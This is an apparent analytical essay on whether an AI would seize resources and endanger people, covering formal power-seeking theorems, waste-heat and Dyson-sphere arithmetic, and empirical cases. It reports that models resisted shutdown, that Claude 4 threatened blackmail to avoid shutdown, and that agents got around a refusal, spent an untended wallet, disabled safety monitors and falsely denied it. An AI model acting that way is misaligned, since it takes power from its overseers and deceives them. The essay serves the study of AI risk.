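Bostrom uses the example of a machine told to make 32 paperclips to show why a finite goal might not limit resource acquisition. If the machine maximises the probability that it has succeeded, it still has a reason to act after making the last clip, because it may have miscounted or some clips may not meet the specification. It can count again, then build better instruments to check the count. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but even a tiny gain is worth pursuing if the machine has no other goal and loses nothing by using more resources.

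A small penalty for using resources changes the result. Suppose the machine begins with a 1 per cent doubt, each check reduces the remaining doubt to a tenth, and each check carries a penalty equal to losing one millionth of its chance of success. The fourth check lowers the doubt from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, a gain of nine millionths, which exceeds the penalty. A fifth would gain only nine tenths of a millionth, so the machine stops after four. It would stop even without any concern for people, as long as it counts its own use of resources as a penalty.

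Seeking more certainty could also put the goal at risk. A new factory might make one paperclip too many, and a war against humanity might destroy the paperclips already in the warehouse. If the machine could lose such a war, its safest plan may be to recount the paperclips and secure the warehouse. A machine that already controlled the planet would risk less by continuing to seek certainty.

Another remedy is to build a satisficer, a system that accepts any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. If it needs to be only 99 per cent sure that there are a million paperclips, it can stop once it reaches that level of confidence. Yudkowsky replies that a satisficer might build a maximiser with the same goal, since this would also produce a 99 per cent chance of success and nothing in the satisficer's goal rules it out. He compares this to a very lazy person who could create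 energetic genies to do the work.

This is a real gap in the proposal, but a satisficer would not necessarily choose a plan just because the plan is acceptable. Counting the clips twice is also good enough, and much simpler than designing a new AI. The danger is greater when the task is hard, because few plans are good enough and delegating to a more capable system may be the easiest of them.

### Systems that only roughly pursue goals

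All these cases assume a machine that works out what its goal implies and acts on the answer. Grace doubts that real systems will do this consistently enough. No physical machine can perform the computation that exact maximisation requires, and Grace calls systems that push towards a goal without maximising it "pseudo-agents". A household robot might consist of a huge number of reflexes, each moving its arms in a certain way when the room is in a certain state. It could tidy the house very reliably without ever looking for strange new ways to make it tidier. Similarly, an AI might make good plans to increase Walmart's profits and never consider manipulating everybody's brains, because that isn't the kind of thing it learned to do.

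Omohundro expects systems that can modify themselves to make their preferences more consistent. If a system prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, it will waste fuel driving in circles, and once it notices this it has a reason to repair its preferences. Grace answers that a repair can fail. A system might prefer apples to bananas, value bananas and oranges equally, and prefer oranges to pears but pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences will still be circular. Grace thinks failures like this are probably rarer than successful repairs, so the example shows only that systems may become consistent slowly. Bostrom also sees no general reason for an agent to remove every inconsistency, since inconsistencies do it little harm if nobody is exploiting them.

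Grace gives another reason to doubt that customers want single-minded systems. If a powerful system of this kind would ruin the world when its goal is slightly wrong, a weaker one would presumably cause its buyer smaller problems. Grace grants that buyers would still accept more of these problems than is good for everyone, because part of the harm falls on other people.

Yudkowsky thinks commercial pressure works against AIs that would use few resources. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that can cure cancer, and he thinks solving such problems requires a system that detects its mistakes, goes back and tries again. As an example, he cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The evaluators had asked the model to break into a piece of software, but a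 fault in the test had kept the software from starting. The model found a second fault, used it to start the software and obtained the answer.

This episode also weakens an older objection. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) argues that a chess program could never seize resources, however powerful it became, because its goal has meaning only within the set of moves its designers let it search. That is true of a chess program, but o1 could act on the computers around it, and it solved its puzzle by using systems outside the puzzle its evaluators had set.

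Yudkowsky's argument is strong evidence that future AI won't consist only of systems that react to inputs without pursuing goals, but it doesn't show that a system that persistently pursues a goal will seek resources its task doesn't require. OpenAI's model worked around a broken test to get an answer, which is very different from acquiring computers in case it later needs to get another answer.

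He has a further argument for systems with a jumble of goals. If training leaves an AI with a hundred different wants, probably at least one of them can always be satisfied a little better with more energy, and one is enough to give the AI a reason to enclose the whole Sun in solar collectors. The arithmetic is on his side if the wants are independent. Even if each has only a 3 per cent chance of being unlimited, the chance that at least one is unlimited is

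1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95 per cent

But the same calculation applies to good wants. If each of the hundred has a 3 per cent chance of including some concern for people, there is also a 95 per cent chance that at least one does. The outcome would then depend on how strong the two kinds of want were and how sharply they conflicted, which we can't determine by counting them.

### Tests of resistance to shutdown

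Self-preservation is easier to test than a desire for unlimited resources. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) regards an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues as the most comprehensive test so far. They gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that its next request for a problem would trigger a script to shut it down. They counted it as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

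An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when the researchers told it to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its work. Its rate fell to 2 per cent when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Thorstad isn't surprised by the high initial rates of resistance, since the researchers had asked the models to finish a task and given them no reason to stop. He is cautious about inferring much more, because this was one study of one harmless task and the persistent resistance came largely from one model. He also reports a follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team on three leading models. Resistance vanished when the team explained that the models could comply by continuing to request the next problem.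 It also vanished when the team told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, though a model that valued its own survival should have resisted more after hearing that.

The models behaved more like the coffee robot than like an animal afraid of death. They protected the task, and most stopped doing so when told that something else mattered more. This is reassuring about models that care what people want. Thorstad compares them to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when asked. A request to stop can also warn an AI that people expect it to do harm. An AI that didn't care what people want would understand this warning equally well but have no reason to heed it.

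Thorstad also discusses a test in which Claude 4 had access to invented emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. This is closer to what Omohundro predicted, because the model used a harmful means that nobody had suggested, but a single contrived scenario can't show how common such behaviour would be.

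### Incidents at OpenAI

More recent evidence comes from agents that did real damage. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A group of OpenAI agents carried out the hack over several days, coordinating on an unauthorised shared message board. OpenAI then set up a public page for such cases. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the page listed 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June.

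In one case, a government website refused an agent's request for data, and the agent got around the refusal and downloaded 24 years of figures on hospital beds. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment from it to complete a task. Both models' written reasoning raised the question of whether their actions were ethical. In the second case, the reasoning concluded that the money was "effectively abandoned".

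These agents are real examples of goal pursuit because they took access and money that weren't theirs to finish a job. They also complicate Thorstad's comparison with himself. He admits that he might bend his scruples from time to time, but says he would not throw them aside for a large gain. The two models could state the relevant scruple, but they generated arguments against it and set it aside for a routine task. Still, nothing in Forlini's account suggests that the second model went on to collect money for later use, as an agent with an unlimited goal would have had reason to do.

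Other agents weakened the systems that were supposed to monitor them. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), one agent switched off security alerts on 3 October while repairing a testing system, after being told not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, another removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. The first agent may have thought its instruction covered security alerts, which would be a bad mistake but not necessarily an attempt to seek power. The second agent's false denial is harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

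Training may have taught the agents to behave like this without any reasoning about power. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, believes that cheating earned rewards when the scoring program failed to detect it. Such a habit might not extend far beyond situations like those in training, whereas an agent that understood why access and money are useful could use that understanding anywhere. The models' written reasoning about the wallet suggests at least some understanding, although the rewards may also have shaped that reasoning.

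The 19 cases don't give a rate, because OpenAI's list doesn't show how many runs went well. The list is probably incomplete, since the company discovered many of the incidents only months later. OpenAI has had some success in reducing the problem. It paused internal use of one new model after such incidents, built tests from the failures, and found that models that did better on those tests also behaved more safely in real use. The model was designed to work for long periods, and OpenAI concluded that it had to check where a whole sequence of actions was leading, as well as whether each action was allowed. A deadline provides less protection the longer an agent runs, because money or computing power it acquires early has more time to be useful.

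## Mathematical models of resource and power seeking

Several researchers have tried to prove parts of the acquisition premise. A proof shows which assumptions the conclusion needs, though it doesn't settle what real AI systems will do. The model closest to the extinction argument comes from Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They ask when an AI that cares about one part of the universe would take resources from another part, where people live.

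### An agent that is indifferent to where people live

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the universe as a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it sends to a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may use up resources, produce more, or change the region's state. Anything that makes further actions possible, including technology, counts as a resource. The agent scores each region's final state, adds up the scores, and follows the plan with the highest total.

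An agent is indifferent to a region if its score for that region is the same whatever happens there. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that always returns the resources the agent puts in and at some point yields extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually return the energy used to make them.

The main theorem concerns an agent that doesn't care what happens in a region, but could gain more resources there than it would use to get them, and has enough resources to do so. If the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere, then every optimal plan takes resources from that region. This is because the agent loses nothing it values by taking them, and extra resources never remove an option. Another theorem shows that an agent that cares about the region to a limited degree still takes resources from it if the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that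 the region's state could matter to the agent.

Neither theorem establishes how many resources the agent takes. Both are consistent with an agent that digs one mine and leaves everything else alone, but extinction requires it to take far more.

### An example with two regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy world called the Bit Universe to show an agent taking nearly everything. A small version has two regions of ten cells each, a factory region and a region where people live. Each cell holds a 1 or a 0. The agent can burn a cell, which yields one unit of energy and permanently ruins the cell, or spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It scores one point for every 1 in the factory region, where all ten cells start as 0. The people's region starts with ten 1s, which the people need to survive.

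If the agent uses only the factory region, it has to burn five cells for the energy to convert the other five, so it scores 5. If it burns the people's ten cells instead, it can convert the whole factory and score 10, so an agent indifferent to the people destroys everything they have.

Suppose the agent also values each 1 that remains in the people's region. Burning two of the people's cells gains it one more 1 in the factory, so it spares the people only if it values each of their cells at more than half a point.

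| Value of each of the people's cells | Score if the agent leaves the people alone | Score if it burns their whole region |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 10 |

The agent's concern also has to match what people need. If they needed half of their cells to be 0, an agent that liked 1s would convert or burn nearly all of those 0s, however highly it valued the region.

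People could also protect themselves by resisting so effectively that the agent had to use a unit of energy to seize each cell, because it would then gain nothing by trying. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that seizing resources would really take so much energy compared with what the Earth offers. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day, and that the plants and other living matter on an average square metre hold roughly ten times as much chemical energy.

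They also don't think that more energy elsewhere would be enough to keep people safe, since the agent could take that energy and the people's too. Energy elsewhere would remove the motive to take the people's energy only if the agent had no use for more. Suppose an empty third region has ten cells to burn. The agent can then convert the whole factory without touching the people, so it has no reason to burn their cells. But if it is indifferent, it has no reason to spare those cells either.

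Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds these results plausible but unsurprising. As a comparison, he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. In his view, the model assumes that the AI would give people little or no weight, which is the claim that most needs an argument. The weights come from outside the model, presumably from the designers, who could give the people's region a large one. The agent would then move resources into that region instead of out of it.

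This is a fair objection to anyone who uses the model without Bostrom's separate premise about goals. But Thorstad's remedy assumes that designers can simply set the weight, which they can't yet do with trained systems.

Thorstad also suggests having the agent multiply the value of each action by the probability that people would judge it not to be catastrophic. In the two-region example, if the agent thought there was a 10 per cent chance that people would accept the burning of their region, the plan's value would drop from 10 to 1, and the agent would leave them alone. This works in the model because the agent applies the rule exactly as written. With a trained system, developers would have to establish that it estimated the probabilities honestly and acted on them.

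### A theorem about most reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) drop the assumption that the agent is indifferent to people. They ask what can be predicted about how an agent would tend to act from its environment alone, without knowing its goal.

The setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in steps. It has a finite set of states and, for each action in each state, the probabilities of the states that could come next. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a policy specifies what the agent does in each state. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

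Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can expect from s onwards if its reward function is R. They subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The fraction in front keeps the result finite for very patient agents. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two.

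A case with one choice illustrates the theorem. An agent can let people switch it off, which leads to one end state, or stay on and pick any of three others. It is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. If the rewards for the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best. The probability that the best state requires staying on is therefore three in four.

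The theorem doesn't require independent draws. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 7, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The 10 falls on the "off" state in 6 of them and on one of the "on" states in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the futures that follow one choice include a relabelled copy of the futures that follow another, then, under some further conditions, at least as many arrangements of any set of rewards favour the first choice as favour the second. This is what they mean when they write that "most" reward functions favour the first choice. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) strengthen the result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. If the larger set of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller one, the ratio of arrangements favouring the larger set to those favouring the smaller is at least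 n to 1, which gives three to one in this example.

"Most" therefore refers to the number of arrangements, regardless of how likely each one is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

The theorem applies to shutdown, which models of this kind often represent as a single state that the agent can never leave. In an example from the video game Pac-Man, a player who goes left dies at once, and a player who goes right can reach thousands of different end states. For most reward functions, a patient agent goes right. The result is a good answer to critics who think people fear power-seeking machines only because they imagine machines with human instincts, since the agents in the model have no instincts.

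But the acquisition premise is about resources, and Turner and colleagues offer only a conjecture about those. They expect that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet understand formally when a power-seeking agent would disempower anyone else.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

No real system follows an optimal policy, so Turner and Tadepalli use a weaker condition. They call a way of making decisions retargetable if changing its settings, such as the reward, can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. An agent that does the same thing whatever its settings is not retargetable. They prove that retargetable decision-makers choose from the larger set under most settings, even if their decisions are far from optimal.

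Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, whatever the reward, so nobody can retarget it towards the other rooms. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, can probably be retargeted. They speculate that more capable training methods will generally be easier to retarget, and that the tendency to seek power will grow with capability.

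The prediction depends on whether one rearranges rewards among the agent's moves or among the outcomes it could reach. Suppose an agent has five possible moves and only one, climbing down a ladder, keeps it alive. Four in five arrangements of rewards among the moves lead to its death, but most arrangements among the outcomes keep it alive. Turner and Tadepalli consider outcomes more relevant because people find an agent useful if they can direct it towards different outcomes. This is a reasonable assumption about how training shapes an agent, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

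Turner has since become much more critical of the original theorem. In a May 2023 note at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal account of the result, Turner describes the post as correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner's objection is that the post treats rewards unrealistically, since a trained agent need not end up pursuing its reward. Turner considers the later paper more realistic on this point.

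### Why the theorem doesn't reach catastrophe

Thorstad objects that the theorem concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe depends on agents seeking so much power that humanity permanently loses control. Turner and colleagues count an agent as more powerful if it is better able to achieve a range of goals, and in that sense someone who wants to save the whales would also seek power.

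He also describes a way to reverse the theorem's prediction. Designers could replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In the example with four end states, if Dreamland has ten states, there are now 13 end states, and the best one is in Dreamland ten times in thirteen. By the reasoning behind the theorem, most agents should then let people send them to Dreamland. If they would, people have an easy way to neutralise a dangerous AI. If they wouldn't, because a clever agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same to it, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents do.

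The second answer seems right. A paperclip maximiser would see no paperclips in any corner of Dreamland, so it would stay out however many corners there were. But that prediction comes from the content of its goal. Omohundro's informal argument already supported the prediction, and counting adds no further support.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on its actual values, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Three quarters of the possible rearrangements would lead him to commit a crime. But his upbringing didn't assign the values at random, so this doesn't show that he narrowly escaped being a criminal. Training doesn't assign an AI's values at random either, although it may go wrong in other ways.

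The philosopher Dmitri Gallow assumes that an agent's desires are random, and still finds only that the agent is biased towards certain choices, not that it is guaranteed to make them. According to Thorstad, these biases favour keeping options open, preserving one's current desires and leaving less to chance. Gallow adds that disempowering people might close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. The list doesn't include a bias towards survival, and *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) reports that Gallow would give no better than even odds that such an agent makes choices that promote its own survival.

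This appears to conflict with the theorem's prediction about shutdown, which relies on treating shutdown as a single state. The world continues after a machine is switched off, and the machine's goals may concern what happens then. The machine is off in many possible futures and on in many others, and whether the second group is larger depends on how finely one divides the futures.

### When agents can be ranked by power

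In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney looks for a more general result. He doesn't assume that the agent collects rewards step by step, and he lets it have any preferences over final outcomes. The agent maximises its expected utility, where utility is a number for how much it values an outcome. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney treats these utilities as chosen at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. An agent counts as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over the outcomes.

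A random agent is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another does, plus something extra. If the position extends the range of possibilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Money or computing power might come close to having this effect. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of these options and still predict which ones random agents prefer.

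An example with four outcomes shows why. Suppose an agent can have either a shield or a magnet. The shield lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. The magnet lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. The shield guarantees it 1, while the magnet gives it an average of 5/6. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, so it averages 1/3 with the shield and 1/2 with the magnet. Someone who doesn't know which kind of agent it is can't predict which tool it will choose, and so can't call either tool more powerful.

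This difficulty largely disappears near absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever its goals, an agent that maximises expected utility can do no better than absolute power, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. The prediction is much weaker in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and may rule out other desirable things, such as a quiet private life.

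The example of the off switch can show how much risk matters. Suppose the agent can safely accept one end state, or it can make a bid for the freedom to choose among three others. With probability q the bid fails and leaves it with nothing. If all rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the share of agents that make the bid is

(1 − q) × 3/4

because the best of three such numbers averages 3/4. With no risk, 75 per cent of agents make the bid. If q is one third, half of them do, and if q is one half, only 37.5 per cent do. When success would give the agent a thousand end states to choose from, the share is almost exactly 1 − q. So nearly all random agents would seize vast power if they were almost sure to succeed, but most would leave it alone if they were more likely to fail. The mathematics therefore supports the acquisition premise best when the power premise is true and the AI has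 a decisive strategic advantage.

Even then, an AI could gain power without people losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. People and an AI with different goals would probably not defer to each other like this, but whether the AI would then use its power to kill people depends on what its goals are.

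### An argument that doesn't average over goals

One can object to the results about random goals that real goals are not random. Clark tries to avoid this objection by starting from a single agent with a particular goal and asking how it would regard people's ability to overrule it.

Suppose an agent expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if people leave it alone and 20 if they intervene. If the chance that they intervene is 10 per cent, it expects 92 units. Lowering that chance to 1 per cent would raise the expected total to 99.2, so the agent has a reason to do this as long as the effort itself reduces the total by less than 7.2 units. The same reasoning applies to any goal that intervention would set back, however common such goals are.

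Clark also has to assume that the agent has consistent preferences that a single number can represent, and that it regards its goal as settled. An agent with a settled goal is sure that it has the right goal and is pursuing it competently, so it sees no value in being corrected. An agent that was unsure what it should be doing might welcome an intervention, because people might know something it didn't. Clark accepts that researchers still dispute how common agents with settled goals are.

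The argument also leaves open how the agent would respond. It might remove the people who could overrule it, make itself indispensable, influence their decisions, or just do as they ask. An agent whose goal includes human welfare can't sensibly kill everybody, but Clark argues that it could still have a reason to manipulate the few people who oversee it, because their welfare is a tiny part of humanity's. Such manipulation could disempower people while leaving everyone alive and well, so it is more relevant to the loss of control than to extinction. Clark also concedes that the argument shows the direction of an incentive but not its strength, so it doesn't predict what the agent will do.

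### What has to come from evidence

The acquisition premise follows almost immediately for an AI that consistently maximises its score, gives no weight to people, can easily take their resources and always has a use for more. When the AI's goals are unknown, the proofs show only that it would tend to prefer having choices, and a moderate risk of failure can outweigh that preference. The proofs can't establish whether trained systems resemble either kind of agent.

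Clark assumes that an agent regards its goal as settled. In shutdown experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, however, most models allowed themselves to be shut down when told to, which an agent that saw no value in correction would not do. Grok 4 was the main exception, so the assumption may describe some systems better than others.

The weight a system gives to people is harder to observe. In the two-region example, the agent burned the people's cells if it valued each of them at less than half a point. Researchers could look for a similar threshold in a real agent by gradually raising the gain from taking something people need and recording when the agent takes it. The result would be informative only if the agent didn't realise it was being tested.

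## How an AI's use of resources could end human life

Bostrom's dependence premise is that people consist of matter that a machine could use, and that they need air, water, food, land, sunlight and a narrow range of temperatures to stay alive. Nearly all the danger comes from these needs, although Yudkowsky's line about the atoms in our bodies is about the matter.

An AI that needed only matter or energy would have little reason to seek out people, because human bodies contain little of either. If the average person weighs 50 kilograms, counting children, eight billion people weigh about 400 billion kilograms. That is less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, which is about 6 × 10^24 kilograms. A body holds perhaps 500 million joules of chemical energy, about as much as two square metres of solar panel generate in three months.

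An average wheat field yields about 3.5 tonnes of grain per hectare each year, which is roughly a sixth of a watt of food energy per square metre. Solar panels on the same field would generate about 30 watts per square metre, nearly two hundred times as much. An AI that needs electricity therefore has a good reason to take the field, even if the people who eat the wheat are of no use to it.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, point out that people need oxygen, liquid water, complex digestible food, and suitable air pressure, temperature and radiation levels, but machines already work under the sea, in space and on Mars. Their argument covers any AI technology that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that nobody could stop, whether or not it is superintelligent or an agent with a goal. A virus can destroy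 a much more intelligent organism just by copying itself, and they think self-replicating machines could do the same to people. Any particular fatal change is unlikely, but so many different changes would be fatal that the chance of at least one is much higher. They conclude that an arbitrarily chosen AI of this kind would probably leave the Earth as unsurvivable as an arbitrarily chosen planet.

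That comparison goes too far, because an AI would start with a habitable planet and change only what its projects affected. MIRI compares people to the crabgrass on a construction site, which builders destroy without thinking about it. But crabgrass survives as a species because builders leave most of the ground alone. An AI's construction would drive people extinct only if it continued until it had changed conditions everywhere.

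### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), the world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of about 19 terawatts (trillion watts). The Earth absorbs far more from the Sun, about 240 watts per square metre on average according to NASA's *Climate and Earth's Energy Budget*, or roughly 122,000 terawatts over the whole surface. Heat from human energy use currently warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree, much less than greenhouse gases do.

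Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate what would happen if energy use kept growing. If r is the ratio of waste heat to absorbed sunlight, and the Earth's average temperature starts at 288 kelvin (15 °C), their formula becomes

warming in °C = 288 × [(1 + r)^(1/4) − 1]

The fourth root appears because a planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so a modest rise in temperature gets rid of a lot of extra heat. Starting from 20 terawatts, waste heat would equal absorbed sunlight after about twelve and a half doublings, with warming of about 55 °C.

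| Doublings of energy use | Terawatts | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.02% | 0.01 °C |
| 5 | 640 | 0.5% | 0.4 °C |
| 8 | 5,120 | 4% | 3 °C |
| 9 | 10,240 | 8% | 6 °C |
| 10 | 20,480 | 17% | 11 °C |
| 11 | 40,960 | 33% | 22 °C |
| 12 | 81,920 | 67% | 39 °C |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of about 6 °C might collapse biodiversity worldwide, and that 12 °C could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At about 42 °C the planet could start to lose its liquid water. An industry that stopped growing at thirty times today's energy use would add less than half a degree, so its heat alone wouldn't prevent people from living alongside it. But growth could be fatal even if it eventually stopped. A thousandfold increase in energy use would bring the Earth close to the 12 °C threshold, and two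 more doublings would leave very few places where anyone could survive.

How long this takes depends on how fast industry grows. At the 2025 rate of 1.7 per cent a year, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, would take about four centuries. If self-replicating machines doubled in number every year, ten doublings would take a decade. MIRI thinks such machines could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months, partly through waste heat. Ten doublings in a hundred days would mean doubling every ten days. An AI whose industry started at a thousandth of the world's energy use would need another ten doublings to reach today's level.

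The oceans would also delay the warming, and Balbi and Lingam's formula gives only the planet's eventual temperature. After ten doublings the waste heat is about 40 watts per square metre, which would warm the top hundred metres of the sea by only about 3 °C a year. An estimate of a few months therefore looks too short unless growth continues well past ten doublings. The delay would give people a little more time, but it wouldn't save them if they couldn't stop the growth.

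These figures assume that the energy comes from fuel, such as uranium for nuclear reactors. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, even covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by only about 27 °C. But panels take up land, and people would lose their farmland before the heat became unbearable. By NASA's estimates, the Earth's surface absorbs about 163 watts of sunlight per square metre. If panels turned a fifth of that into electricity, covering every continent would supply about 4,900 terawatts, just under eight doublings of today's energy use.

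An AI might limit the warming because its chips and solar cells work less well when they are hot. This would protect people only if the machines needed the planet to be as cool as people do, and chips routinely run at temperatures that would kill a person.

### The loss of sunlight

The Sun gives off about 386 trillion terawatts, and only about a two-billionth of this reaches the Earth. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors to capture the rest. People now call this a Dyson sphere, or a Dyson swarm if the collectors are separate. Humanity's current energy use would have to double about 44 times to equal the Sun's output.

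Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no use for people's bodies would still kill them if it enclosed the Sun or took it apart, because the Earth would freeze. Whether it would freeze depends on what happens to the Sun's energy. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) explains that a Dyson sphere, a set of energy collectors around a star, has to radiate away all the energy it consumes as waste heat. Collectors between the Sun and the Earth would block the daylight but could send out a similar amount of energy as infrared. The Earth might then stay fairly warm, but people would starve because crops can't grow on infrared. The Earth would freeze if the AI instead stored the energy, beamed it elsewhere or used it to lift material off the Sun.

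The same study finds that making a sphere larger brings very little return on the extra material. An AI trying to use material efficiently would therefore probably keep its collectors close to the Sun, where they would block sunlight from reaching Earth.

Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, finds that life on Earth could survive a larger swarm, one that formed a sphere of solar panels around the Sun, only if the sphere extended beyond the Earth's orbit. Even then, the planet would get warmer. Business Today's *Kardashev's Curse?* reports his estimate that a complete swarm near the Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 °C and vaporise the oceans.

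Peters also describes a partial swarm that would leave the Earth habitable. At a little over twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, it could turn 4 per cent of the Sun's power into electricity while warming the Earth by less than 3 °C. That would supply about 800 billion times as much power as humanity uses now. But an AI would need a reason to stop at 4 per cent, and the paperclip maximiser has none, because it could make more paperclips with the rest of the Sun's power.

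### Living things as fuel

Soares also points out that plants and animals contain energy. He gives the same estimate as in his paper with Benson-Tilsen, that they hold about ten times as much energy per square metre as a day's sunlight provides, but says he hasn't done the calculation for years.

His figure is about right for land. Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, most of it in land plants, and burning all of them would release about 2.2 × 10^22 joules. That is about 145 million joules per square metre of land, or about ten times the average of 14 million joules of sunlight that each square metre absorbs in a day. If the oceans are included, the ratio falls to about three.

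The energy stored in living things would matter less to an AI as its industry grew. All living things contain enough energy to meet the world's present needs for more than 35 years, so an AI whose industry was still about the size of ours might have a use for the energy in forests. An AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would collect the same amount in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

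In his reply to Soares, Christiano calls the gain from burning the biosphere "a rounding error" compared with the gain from building industry as fast as possible without protecting the human habitat. He also considers climate damage from rapid industrialisation a much more important and plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. The arithmetic supports this view, since waste heat becomes dangerous after nine or ten doublings of energy use, while enclosing the Sun takes about 44. An AI's industry might therefore make the Earth uninhabitable before the AI could block the Sun, unless it did most of its building in space.

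### People as a source of rival AIs

People might also be dangerous to an AI because they could build a rival to it. Soares argues that if humanity has just built one superintelligence, it could build another, which might be able to threaten the first even if people could not. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill everyone than to secure all its infrastructure against an unknown rival, or to monitor clever people who were trying to avoid detection.

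Christiano replies that a very powerful AI could prevent this using very few resources. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of people seriously inconveniencing it much lower than one in a billion. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, suggests that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person. The guards could also run people's homes and local machinery, and Shulman expects them to need only a modest amount of energy compared with human bodies. The AI might not have to watch individuals, because building a superintelligence takes advanced chips and very large data centres, which are much harder to hide than a person.

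Guarding people would take few resources, but killing them might take even fewer, and a completely indifferent AI would choose whichever option took less. Christiano's reply therefore holds only if the AI has at least a slight reason to keep people alive. The threat from a rival is greatest early on, before the AI controls the world's chip factories. At that stage the AI might still depend on human workers, and an attempt to kill everyone would be more likely to fail.

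### Why the size of space doesn't protect people

Many people object that an AI would not need the Earth because far more matter and energy are available elsewhere. It could mine asteroids, build solar collectors in space and leave people alone.

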